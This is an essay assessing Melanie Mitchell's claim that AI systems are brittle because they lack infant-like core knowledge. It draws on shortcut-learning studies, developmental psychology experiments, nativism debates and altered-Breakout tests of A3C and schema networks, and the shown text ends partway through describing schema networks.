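# Melanie Mitchell's argument that AI is brittle because it lacks core knowledge

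## Brittleness, common sense and core knowledge

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can match or beat people on a test and then fail when someone changes the problem in a way that would not trouble a person. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes it to a lack of common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of the physical and social world and the ability to use it in new situations. She argues that human common sense rests on what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, space, number and other minds that infants show.

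Mitchell claims both that AI systems are brittle and that missing core knowledge is the reason. Experimenters can check the first claim by slightly changing a problem and comparing scores before and after. The second is much harder to check, because a system might fail on altered problems for other reasons, such as lopsided training examples, that infant-like knowledge would not have fixed.

### How the systems learn

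Most current AI systems are neural networks, and "deep learning" means training networks that have many layers. Mitchell describes the process in a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*. Numbers that encode the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, enter at the bottom layer. Each layer transforms them using adjustable numbers called weights and passes the result up, and the top layer gives the output, such as the breed of a dog. During training, the network produces an output, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates which weights to change and by how much, and a separate program changes them to make the right answer more probable next time.

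A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. It receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Mitchell gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he…, for which the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, had about 175 billion weights. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, partly by having human workers pick the best of several answers. They train some LLMs, known as reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

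During this training, nobody tells the network what an object or a person is. An LLM learns about such things only because doing so helps it predict text or earn approval for its answers. Unlike an infant, it also lacks embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts on the world.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Training rewards a network for right answers, however it reaches them. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing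 about what they looked like.

A rule like this is a shortcut, a statistical cue that gives right answers on familiar data without capturing the intended concept. An ordinary test cannot expose it, because machine learning researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the cue is present in both. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with photographs of cows. Most show cows on grass, so a network can learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

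Mitchell uses an example from medicine. Researchers reported in 2018 that a neural network could classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. But according to the Yale Review essay, the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. This happened because clinicians place a ruler beside a lesion to record its size and, as *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer skin diagnosis, points out, they measure the lesions that worry them.

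Networks can exploit even a weak cue, as they did with the ruler. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made what they called a very rough count in a popular public collection of such images, and found some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous ones and 5% of the benign ones. About one image in ten in the collection showed cancer. If the rough count holds throughout, a little under one in four images with a ruler showed cancer, and the rest were benign.

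They also exploited colored patches, which appeared in about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones. Rieger and colleagues measured how much this hurt performance using AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one. On images without patches, a network trained on the full collection scored 0.87, against 0.88 for one trained without any patched images. So a network can rely on a shortcut and still lose little performance on a given test. How much it loses elsewhere depends on how often the cue is absent or misleading there.

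Newer kinds of model have the problem too. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models from 2023 that take both images and text. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. When the researchers painted such marks onto pictures of plain skin, one of the models gave a higher probability to "malignant". When the prompt included worked examples, the effect persisted for darker skin but disappeared for lighter skin. Because these models are small and old, the results don't show how strong the effect is in the best systems of late 2026.

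On its own, the ruler case seems to support the core-knowledge explanation only weakly, because either of two kinds of knowledge would have prevented the network's error.

An infant may grasp that the ruler is a separate object from the skin beside it, but does not know why doctors use rulers, a fact about medical practice that dermatologists learn as adults.

Geirhos and colleagues instead attribute the cause to the data and to the assumptions built into a network's design. The star and moon pictures contained nothing to indicate that the network should classify them by shape rather than position. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same detectors at every position in an image. This design is a small example of built-in knowledge, which is structure that designers put into a system before it learns.

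### Expert systems, Cyc and the missing obvious facts

AI systems were brittle before deep learning. In the 1980s, companies and universities built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists in a narrow field. Brachman and Levesque (2022) write in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that these programs gave unreasonable answers, or none, when a problem lay just outside their expertise. This was partly because the rules left out facts that every specialist took for granted, such as the fact that people who die stay dead.

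The computer scientist Doug Lenat led Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge. Its staff entered everyday facts by hand in a formal language. One such fact was that you can't pick something up unless you are near it. The collection grew to millions of items, and by 2019 Cyc also had more than 1,100 modules for drawing conclusions from them. Other researchers wrote formal theories of everyday physics, time and other minds. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank instead tried to organize memories of typical situations, so that a program could handle a new case by recalling a similar one.

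Brachman and Levesque judge that none of this produced a system with general common sense, and they don't think adding more facts would have produced one. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively in pursuit of practical goals. A person walking the dog mostly follows a routine, but when something odd happens, they use common sense to quickly find a plausible explanation or decide what to do next. Cyc had no routine and no goals of its own. Brachman and Levesque call it a "fancy calculator" because somebody had to pose the question and choose the relevant facts.

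Their verdict on AI predates ChatGPT, and LLMs have since absorbed from text many of the facts that Cyc's staff typed in. The distinction between having knowledge and using it is still a good one, and it weakens any simple version of the core-knowledge explanation, because a system might have an infant's knowledge of objects and fail to use it.

### The core systems

Infants don't yet understand sentences, so they can't have learned what they know from sentences like Cyc's. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) describes what they do know and how it is organized. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, did the most to develop the theory. She and Katherine Kinzler propose four systems, perhaps five, and reject the views that the mind is a single all-purpose learner or a collection of hundreds of specialized devices. Each system has its own principles and characteristic limits, and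 researchers can use those limits to recognize it in babies, adults and other animals.

The object system relies on the principles of cohesion (an object moves as one connected whole), continuity (it travels along an unbroken path) and contact (objects don't affect one another at a distance). With these principles, an infant can tell where one object ends and another begins, and keep track of an object that has moved out of view. The system handles only about three objects at a time and doesn't extend to sand piles or liquids. Adults show a similar limit when they try to follow several moving objects at once.

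Infants have different expectations of agents than of objects. They don't expect people to obey the contact principle, since one person can react to another from across a room. They expect agents to have goals, to pursue them efficiently, and to respond to one another. An agent doesn't need a face, but if it has one, even newborns are sensitive to where it is looking. Infants don't attribute goals to the motion of inanimate things.

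The number system is approximate, and its accuracy depends on the ratio between the two quantities being compared. Six-month-old infants need a ratio of about 2, so they can tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12, while adults need only 1.15 to 1.3. The system works for sounds and actions as well as for things seen, and it supports rough addition and subtraction. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers beyond three, compare large quantities about as accurately as educated French adults.

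The last of the four systems deals with the geometry of space. A young child who is disoriented in a room reorients herself using the distances and angles of the walls and the difference between left and right. Under some conditions she ignores an obvious landmark such as a colored wall. Adults use such landmarks, but they also rely mainly on the shape of the room when a verbal or spatial task is occupying them.

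The possible fifth system concerns social partners. In one experiment, six-month-olds watched films of two bilingual women, one speaking English and the other Spanish. When both women then smiled in silence, the infants tended to look longer at the one who had spoken English, the infants' native language. One-year-olds in Boston preferred a snack offered by an English speaker to one offered by a French speaker.

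The list has since changed. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts at least six systems: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Navigation and geometry are now separate, and the social system concerns beings who share experiences, whereas the 2007 version stressed group membership. Anyone who says that a machine lacks core knowledge therefore has to specify which list they mean. The AI researcher François Chollet drew on Spelke's systems for the knowledge that his ARC puzzles presuppose.

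Spelke also argues that the systems are ancient and that humans share them with many animals, including rodents. If so, a story in Geirhos and colleagues is a difficulty for the core-knowledge explanation, because it describes rats that took a shortcut despite having core knowledge. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color, which was surprising because rats have poor color vision. They were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for odor, the ability vanished. Geirhos and colleagues heard the story by personal communication, so it is weak evidence.

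### Reading an infant's gaze

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who dominated the study of child development for much of the twentieth century, would have disputed much of this. Babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after watching someone cover it with a cloth. Piaget concluded that young infants lack object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

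Searching takes more than knowing that the toy still exists, though. The baby also has to remember the toy, plan, and coordinate several hand movements. Later researchers wanted a less demanding measure and settled on how long infants look. Infants grow bored with a repeated event and look away, but they look longer at something that strikes them as new or surprising. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) used this to test object permanence in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*.

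1. A five-month-old watches a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infant loses interest.
2. The experimenters put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen will hide it.
3. In the possible event, the screen swings up and stops when it reaches the hidden box.
4. In the impossible event, the screen swings on through the space that the box occupies.

The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the full swing they had already tired of and the possible event contained a new, shorter movement. If only the novelty of the movement mattered, they should have looked longer at the possible event. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and expected it to block the screen. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger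 babies. Among the youngest, only those who had grown bored quickly in the first phase showed the effect.

That detail is a reason for doubt, because a baby who hasn't finished taking in an event may prefer to see more of it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested this possibility with 36 infants. Each group first grew used to one event: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a swing that seemed to pass through one. All the infants then saw these three events and a fourth, a short swing with no block. If infants look longer at events because they are impossible, the swing through the block should hold their attention whatever they saw before. If they respond to familiarity and novelty, their looking should depend on the combination of the earlier event and the new one. The researchers found that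 familiarity and novelty explained the looking times.

So the most famous experiment in the field has a serious rival explanation. The case for early object knowledge doesn't depend on it alone, since Spelke reviews many other experiments, some with newborns. But a long look is weak evidence, and researchers need several controls to establish what the infant found interesting.

The baby who doesn't search for the toy also illustrates the distinction between performance and competence, which matters for machines. Performance is a score on a task, and competence is the ability the task is meant to reveal. Wilcox, Nadel and Rosser (1996), in *Location memory in healthy preterm and full term infants*, describe the view that infants fail at searching because they have trouble turning knowledge into action. On that view, Piaget was wrong to infer from infants' poor performance that they lacked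 competence.

The same can happen with an LLM. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, Mitchell cites a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank on small language models. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly when asked to judge grammar.

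Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, is a famous case of the opposite mistake. He appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans performed excellently by reading people's expressions, without any competence in arithmetic.

### Inborn or learned early

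Spelke holds that core systems work at birth. Her best evidence comes from animals and babies with almost no visual experience. Newly hatched chicks and newborn babies can perceive the complete shape of a partly hidden moving object, although the babies do so only when it moves in rapid jumps, as if under a strobe light. Rats raised in the dark avoid an apparent drop the first time they see one.

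Results from older infants are much weaker evidence that knowledge is innate, because infants learn fast. Spelke and Kinzler report that babies prefer to look at faces of the race they see most, and studies find such preferences by three months. The five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment had had considerably longer to learn about solid objects. Even a system that works at birth may depend partly on a kind of practice before birth. In fetal mice, spontaneous activity in the retina produces patterns that resemble what the animal will later see as it moves, and Spelke allows that this activity may either give rise to depth perception or sharpen it.

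Some researchers accept only part of the list. *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* treats space, objects and actions as fundamental but number as a cultural construct, on the grounds that people have to learn exact number and some cultures do without it. This disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the core number system that Spelke and Kinzler describe is approximate, and both sides say that animals have an approximate sense of number.

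Mitchell considers it controversial whether such concepts are inborn, but clear that people have them, which is all the core-knowledge explanation of brittleness requires. Whether the concepts are inborn would still matter for repairing a brittle system. If infants learn about objects from a few months of looking and touching, better training data might teach a machine the same things, but if evolution supplied the knowledge, designers may have to build some of it in.

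### The helper and the hinderer

Mitchell's lecture recounts a dispute that shows how unsettled findings about infants can be. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants as young as six months prefer those who help others. The infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed the circle up to the top from below, and in another a square pushed it back down to the bottom from above. When offered the triangle and the square afterward, almost all the infants reached for the triangle, which had helped. Control experiments seemed to rule out simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward motion.

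In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle bounced briefly when it reached the top with the triangle's help, but didn't bounce in the scenes with the hinderer. The controls had missed this difference, and the infants may just have liked the bouncing. Scarf's group restaged the scenes with the circle bouncing at the top after being helped, at the bottom after being hindered, or in both places. The infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and they split evenly when the circle bounced in both scenes.

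Hamlin answered in 2015 with new experiments, which indicated that small differences in Scarf's staging might have kept the infants from seeing that the circle was trying to get somewhere, and therefore that it was being helped. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories published a repeat of the original study with many more infants. They found no significant preference for the helper or the hinderer.

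That result is strong evidence against the 2007 claim, but it concerns only a preference, and infants who can tell the two puppets apart may still reach for either. It doesn't affect the evidence on hidden objects. Getting this far on one question about babies and puppets took 17 years and at least three research groups, and Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely test one another's claims with similar persistence.

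## Mitchell's argument, step by step

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell asks why AI research keeps swinging between optimism and disappointment. She blames four mistaken assumptions about intelligence. Her argument about brittleness is split between the introduction and the conclusion. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. Deep learning systems make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training data, even when a person would not notice the difference or would ignore it.
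2. They make these errors because they have learned shortcuts to the right answers instead of the concepts their trainers had in mind.
3. People cope with new situations because they have common sense, which lets them recognize what is going on, predict what will happen and decide what to do.
4. Common sense rests on the core knowledge that infants have, on the ability to abstract from particular cases to general concepts, and on the ability to make analogies with past experience.
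5. Machines will therefore need core knowledge, abstraction and analogy if they are to have common sense.

### Observation and inference

Only the claim that systems fail on changed inputs is a plain observation. The claim about shortcuts is an observation in some cases, such as the star and moon pictures, where the network failed after the researchers moved the shapes. For deep learning in general it is an inference, which Mitchell makes cautiously. She writes that the sources of brittleness are "still not completely understood", and that researchers disagree about whether more layers and more data would be enough or something more fundamental is missing.

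Mitchell infers that AI systems rely on shortcuts because they lack common sense. She argues directly for this kind of explanation only in the case of expert systems, which she says were brittle because the specialists who wrote the rules relied on knowledge they weren't aware of using. Neural networks may be different. A network may have plenty of relevant information in its training data and still learn a shortcut, because the shortcut earns the same reward.

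Mitchell relies on developmental psychology for her account of what common sense consists of, citing Spelke and Kinzler. Her list of core knowledge adds time and causality to theirs but leaves out number, so a machine that couldn't compare quantities might have all the core knowledge on her list but not on theirs.

The conclusion about machines seems to me the weakest step, if "need" means that nothing else would work.

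People rely on core knowledge, but a machine might become robust in another way. For example, a convolutional network can't use position as a shortcut in the star and moon pictures, even though it has no notion of an object. Mitchell argues in a footnote that machines that work among people will still need to know the basic things people know. That is a reasonable practical case for giving household robots humanlike knowledge, but it doesn't establish what causes the errors.

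The argument is also hard to refute because Mitchell names three ingredients. If a system had an infant's grasp of objects and still failed on altered problems, she could answer that it lacked abstraction or analogy. A system that handled altered everyday problems as well as people do but failed direct tests of core knowledge would be stronger evidence against her argument, because it would show that machines can manage without that knowledge.

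### From the barrier of meaning to jagged intelligence

Mitchell had most of the argument, except the part about infants, by November 2018. That month she published an opinion essay that took up the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's question of whether AI would ever crash through "the barrier of meaning". Her examples included her phone transcribing "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man", and Google Translate using the French word for a writing pen in a sentence about a pig's pen. She concluded that the programs didn't understand what they processed. She wrote that human understanding depends on commonsense knowledge of the world and of other creatures, and on the ability to generalize, form abstract concepts and make analogies.

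Some practitioners agreed with her. A blog discussion from the same month, *Melanie Miller says as someone who has worked in A.I. for decades* (2018), which gets her name wrong, includes remarks by someone who had worked on speech recognition at Bell Labs and thought the technology was still so far behind people that the difference was more of kind than of degree.

In 2018, Mitchell advised stepping back from ever bigger networks and data collections to study intelligence itself. The field mostly built bigger networks instead, and she was surprised by how far training on huge amounts of human language and images took AI. "I never would've dreamed it," she said in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast episode from July 2026.

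Mitchell began drawing on infant development in her argument around the time of her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In Mindscape's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she described common sense as knowledge that people are born with or learn very early. A self-driving car without it can't tell that a snowman beside the road won't step into traffic. She doubted that a neural network could learn what an object or a cause is from data alone, and said, "We may have to build some things in." She also described a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that was paying teams to simulate a baby's development up to 18 months and test the result with psychologists' experiments on infants. The Santa Fe Institute, where Mitchell works, summarized an essay she wrote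 for the magazine Aeon as saying that teaching an AI to think like a baby would make it more trustworthy.

By 2026 her emphasis had shifted to analogy and "world models", meaning internal models of how things work. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), a March interview, she said that dealing with novelty takes both, and that LLMs don't yet have that capacity. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarizes a March 2021 workshop where she had already tentatively described intelligence as involving a model of oneself and one's surroundings that can be run forward to make predictions. But she also told Riley that human generality comes more from living among other people than from individual intelligence, and that she was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body.

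Her June essay in The Yale Review is about "jagged intelligence", in which a system excels at some problems and fails at others that look similar. AI systems that are skilled at one thing often lack related skills that a person would probably have. Without appealing to core knowledge, she suggests that this unevenness arises because LLMs learn by imitating human language, whereas people actively seek information, have bodies and care what happens to them. She grants that text contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, but concludes from LLMs' strange errors that any world models they have are unlike ours.

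Mitchell therefore claims across all eight years that AI systems are brittle, but she emphasizes the core-knowledge explanation most from 2019 to 2021. Much of what she says in 2026 does not depend on that explanation.

### What is inborn, and what a machine would need

Nativism is the view that people are born with substantial knowledge, or with learning mechanisms specialized for particular subjects. Mitchell has leaned toward it without committing to it. She said on Mindscape that nobody knows for sure, but that there is much evidence for inborn concepts that get learning started. In 2021 she called core knowledge "perhaps innate", and she has since called the question controversial.

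The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *5 myths about learning and innateness*. He guesses that humans are born with many learning mechanisms, and argues that anyone who values learning should welcome innateness, because inborn structure guides learning. His example is taste aversion. An animal that eats something and soon falls ill will avoid that taste for a long time. It has to learn which food to avoid, but it is born ready to connect illness with taste. Unlike Cyc's typed-in facts, this kind of built-in knowledge makes some lessons easier to learn without supplying them.

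In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues took a position closer to Mitchell's. They wanted machines to have "start-up software", including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, that later learning could build on. Their case depends much more on children having this grasp early than on how they acquire it.

Psychologists haven't settled where core knowledge comes from in humans either. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, praise Spelke's survey of the evidence but object to her assumption that core knowledge is simply a product of evolution. They argue that this leaves out the developmental process that produces the knowledge in each child.

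If a network with very little built-in structure learned about objects from video and then stopped failing on altered problems, that would count against Marcus's remedy. But it would support Mitchell's explanation, because the network would have become less brittle by acquiring the knowledge she says it lacked.

### The case against building knowledge in

Mitchell said on the Mindscape podcast that many deep learning researchers regard building knowledge into AI as both cheating and ineffective. Designers can't foresee every situation, so hand-written rules fail in the situations they missed. Expert systems consisted of built-in knowledge and were still brittle, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI less brittle this way.

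Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), generalized the point in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He described a pattern in the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know about the subject into a program, and it improves. Later the improvement levels off, and a method that relies on more computation, through search or learning, overtakes it. He thought designers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects and agents, which are all on Spelke's list, and should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself.

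Sutton's examples are impressive, and LLMs have since added to them. Mitchell acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that attempts to build human psychology into AI had been less successful than learning from data. But Sutton's examples mostly concern how well programs perform at their best, and a program can set records and still be brittle. The successful programs also had some built-in structure. Sutton mentions convolution, and Marcus pointed out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the tree search in DeepMind's Go programs is built in too. The practical disagreement is over how much structure to build in and how specific it should be.

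Yann LeCun, who did much to develop convolutional networks, debated Marcus on this at New York University in 2017. LeCun wanted as little built-in structure as possible and expected machines to learn how the world works largely by observing it and predicting what comes next. In a 2022 essay that The Yale Review quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". So LeCun agrees with much of Mitchell's diagnosis but rejects the solution she considered in 2019.

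Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has more confidence in what networks can learn from text. He argued in 2023 that a network has to learn about whatever produced the words, including people's hopes and motives, to predict the next word well. For example, a model that has to finish a story about a dropped glass will do better if it represents what happens to dropped glasses. If he is right, a large enough LLM could learn much of core knowledge without anyone building it in.

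Yet Sutskever also said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. The two statements are compatible, but together they pose a problem for the core-knowledge explanation. They suggest that a network might learn a good deal about the world and still be brittle because of how it learns.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

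Researchers can investigate why an AI system is brittle with an altered-task test, which compares its scores before and after a task is changed. If the score drops and people don't have trouble with the same change, the system is brittle. To learn about the cause, researchers have to look at which changes lower the score and what restores it. A lack of core knowledge is one possible explanation, but there are at least four others.

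| Suspected cause | Where scores should fall | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing core knowledge | On changes that involve objects, agents, number or space, in any wording or format | Teaching that knowledge or building it in |
| Skewed training data | On versions that are rare in the data, whatever their subject | Training on examples of the rare versions |
| Traces of next-word prediction | Where the right answer is an unlikely sequence of words | A version of the task whose right answer is a likely sequence |
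| Weak perception | On pictures, but much less on accurate descriptions of them | A text version, or better image processing |
| Too little reasoning before answering | On problems with several steps, especially when the model answers at once | A reasoning model, or more room to work |

An example in The Yale Review fits the data explanation. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Its training data probably included the older problems or very similar ones. A lack of core knowledge, such as what infants know about objects, would not explain why the model did worse on problems published after that date.

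Mitchell described another case to Quanta Magazine, in which an AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. The system still scored well when the experimenters removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was statistically linked to the right answers. If the experimenters had only altered the diagrams, a failure might have looked like poor spatial understanding.

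In the abstract of her 2025 keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell also suggests that AI researchers' neglect of proper experimental methods may be part of the reason systems excel on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, but struggle with real tasks.

Missing core knowledge and skewed data are the hardest causes to tell apart, because people seldom write down what every infant knows. If a model fails on stories about hidden objects and improves after training on more of them, it may have learned that hidden objects continue to exist, or only how such stories usually go. A researcher could then test the same knowledge with a different kind of problem, such as a question about what a robot will find behind a screen. If the model also improves on that kind of problem without having seen similar ones, it is more likely to have learned that hidden objects continue to exist.

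Very large training sets make this kind of test hard to run. When Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell whether AI systems still failed to transfer their skills, she said she didn't know how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything". Researchers outside AI companies usually can't check whether a supposedly new problem was in the training data.

### Moravec's paradox and the objection from progress

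An obvious objection to Mitchell is that AI has achieved too much for her argument to be right. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, writes that three years after OpenAI said its models were good at grade-school mathematics, the company's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

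Mitchell's argument allows for machines that do well at tasks people find hard. In 2021 she listed "solving complex mathematical problems", along with chess, Go and translation, among the things that are hard for people but relatively easy for machines. She was drawing on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec attributed this to evolution, which refined perception and movement, both mostly unconscious, over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People therefore underestimate the difficulty of things they do without effort.

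Mathematics also suits machines because a computer can check a proof. In July 2026 Mitchell compared AI's mathematical discoveries to a program that Doug Lenat, who later led Cyc, wrote in the 1970s. It produced hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She told Quanta Magazine that she didn't know how far newer systems worked this way. A proof checker can at least reject wrong attempts automatically, but no comparable tool can check a judgment about whether a snowman will cross the road.

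Still, Moravec's paradox has a mixed record of predicting what machines will do next. The same passage from 2021 lists "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT was holding fluent conversations by the end of 2022. If believers in the paradox can decide afterward that whatever a machine has mastered was easy for machines, no achievement can count against them. Mathematics is a fair success for Mitchell because she named it in advance, but she also named conversation in advance, so it should count as a miss.

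Progress in mathematics also challenges a different part of her argument. In 2021 she wrote that nobody knew how to give machines the ability to abstract and make analogies. Since then, an AI system has solved the unit distance problem, a geometry question posed by Paul Erdős, by joining two areas of mathematics in a way that hardly anyone had tried. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she considers this creative. Joining distant ideas looks a lot like analogy, so machines seem to have some of what she thought they lacked, at least in mathematics. The result is much weaker evidence about whether they understand objects and other minds.

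An AI system can achieve such feats and still be brittle. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. On that view, we can't conclude from a great proof that a system is reliable on simple problems, or from a silly mistake that it lacks general intelligence.

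In June 2026 Mitchell wrote that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what a system can do in the real world. Her main example in The Yale Review is radiology. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would surpass them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. She adds that a job is more than a collection of tasks, because the worker has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change.

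The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work than most benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent scored 2.5%, though AI systems were already beating people on many exams. That gap is what Mitchell's claim would lead us to expect. But in November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and listed two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%.

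Such a steep rise suggests that the high exam scores of 2025 were partly an early sign of practical ability, and that Mitchell's "rarely" was too strong. Her distinction between tasks and jobs holds up better. Unlike a radiologist's work, a freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a delivery, and the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half the projects. The index also doesn't measure brittleness, because agents aren't retested on slightly changed versions of the same project.

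## Breakout with the paddle moved

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player is penalized for letting the ball get past the paddle. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind reported a program that learned to play a set of Atari games at a human level from only the screen and the score. Two years later, a group at the AI company Vicarious tested such a program on slightly changed versions of Breakout.

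### Learning from pixels and score

The Vicarious group trained an agent with A3C, then one of the best reinforcement learning methods. Such an agent starts with random weights and no description of the game, and repeats the same loop many thousands of times.

1. The pixels of the screen enter a neural network. Agents usually receive the last few frames together, which lets the network detect which way the ball is moving.
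2. The network gives a probability for each action, such as moving left or right, and an estimate of the points still to come.
3. The agent picks an action according to those probabilities, and the game moves on.
4. If the agent then earns more than the estimate, an algorithm changes the weights to make that action more probable on similar screens. If it earns less, the action becomes less probable.

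The agent learns to map patterns of pixels to actions. It never has to predict where the ball will go, and it isn't told that the screen contains a ball.

The paddle was at the same height throughout training, so a rule that worked only at that height earned as many points as a more general one. Convolution would have prevented the position shortcut with the stars and moons, but it gives little protection here. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard network for Atari games, in which the convolutional layers feed into a layer with separate weights for each part of the screen. The agent's actions can therefore depend on exactly where things are.

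### The altered games

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) compared the A3C agent with their own system, the schema network. Both learned an ordinary version of Breakout and then played altered versions without further training. In one, the paddle was a few pixels higher. Another had a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around. In a third, a group of bricks vanished when hit and reappeared somewhere else. The last had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

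| Version of the game | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object labels | Schema network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle raised | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

These are average points per game. The A3C figures come from the best two of five training runs, while the schema network figures are averages over all five, which gave A3C an advantage.

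The table doesn't show how far A3C fell, because Kansky and colleagues didn't report its score on the standard game. Vicarious' blog post about the work, *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), reports "expert scores" on that game but gives no number. A3C was also trained for only 200,000 frames. Delfosse and colleagues train their Atari agents for 10 million steps of four frames each, although Vicarious wrote its own version of Breakout, which may have been quicker to learn. The scores also varied widely, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 20 points when the paddle was raised.

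The blog post does give before-and-after scores for Space Invaders. A3C averaged 44.2 points out of a possible 50. When the researchers made the bunkers that shelter the player's ship 3% higher, its average fell to 34.5, a loss of just over a fifth. The schema network's average fell from 46.5 to 45.4. A person would hardly notice the change to the bunkers, so A3C was brittle here too, but it still played far better than a random player.

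### How a schema network works

Before a schema network can work, a separate vision system has to find and track the objects on the screen. In the Breakout experiment, the network received each pixel of each object as a separate item, labelled with the part of the brick, paddle, wall or ball it belonged to.

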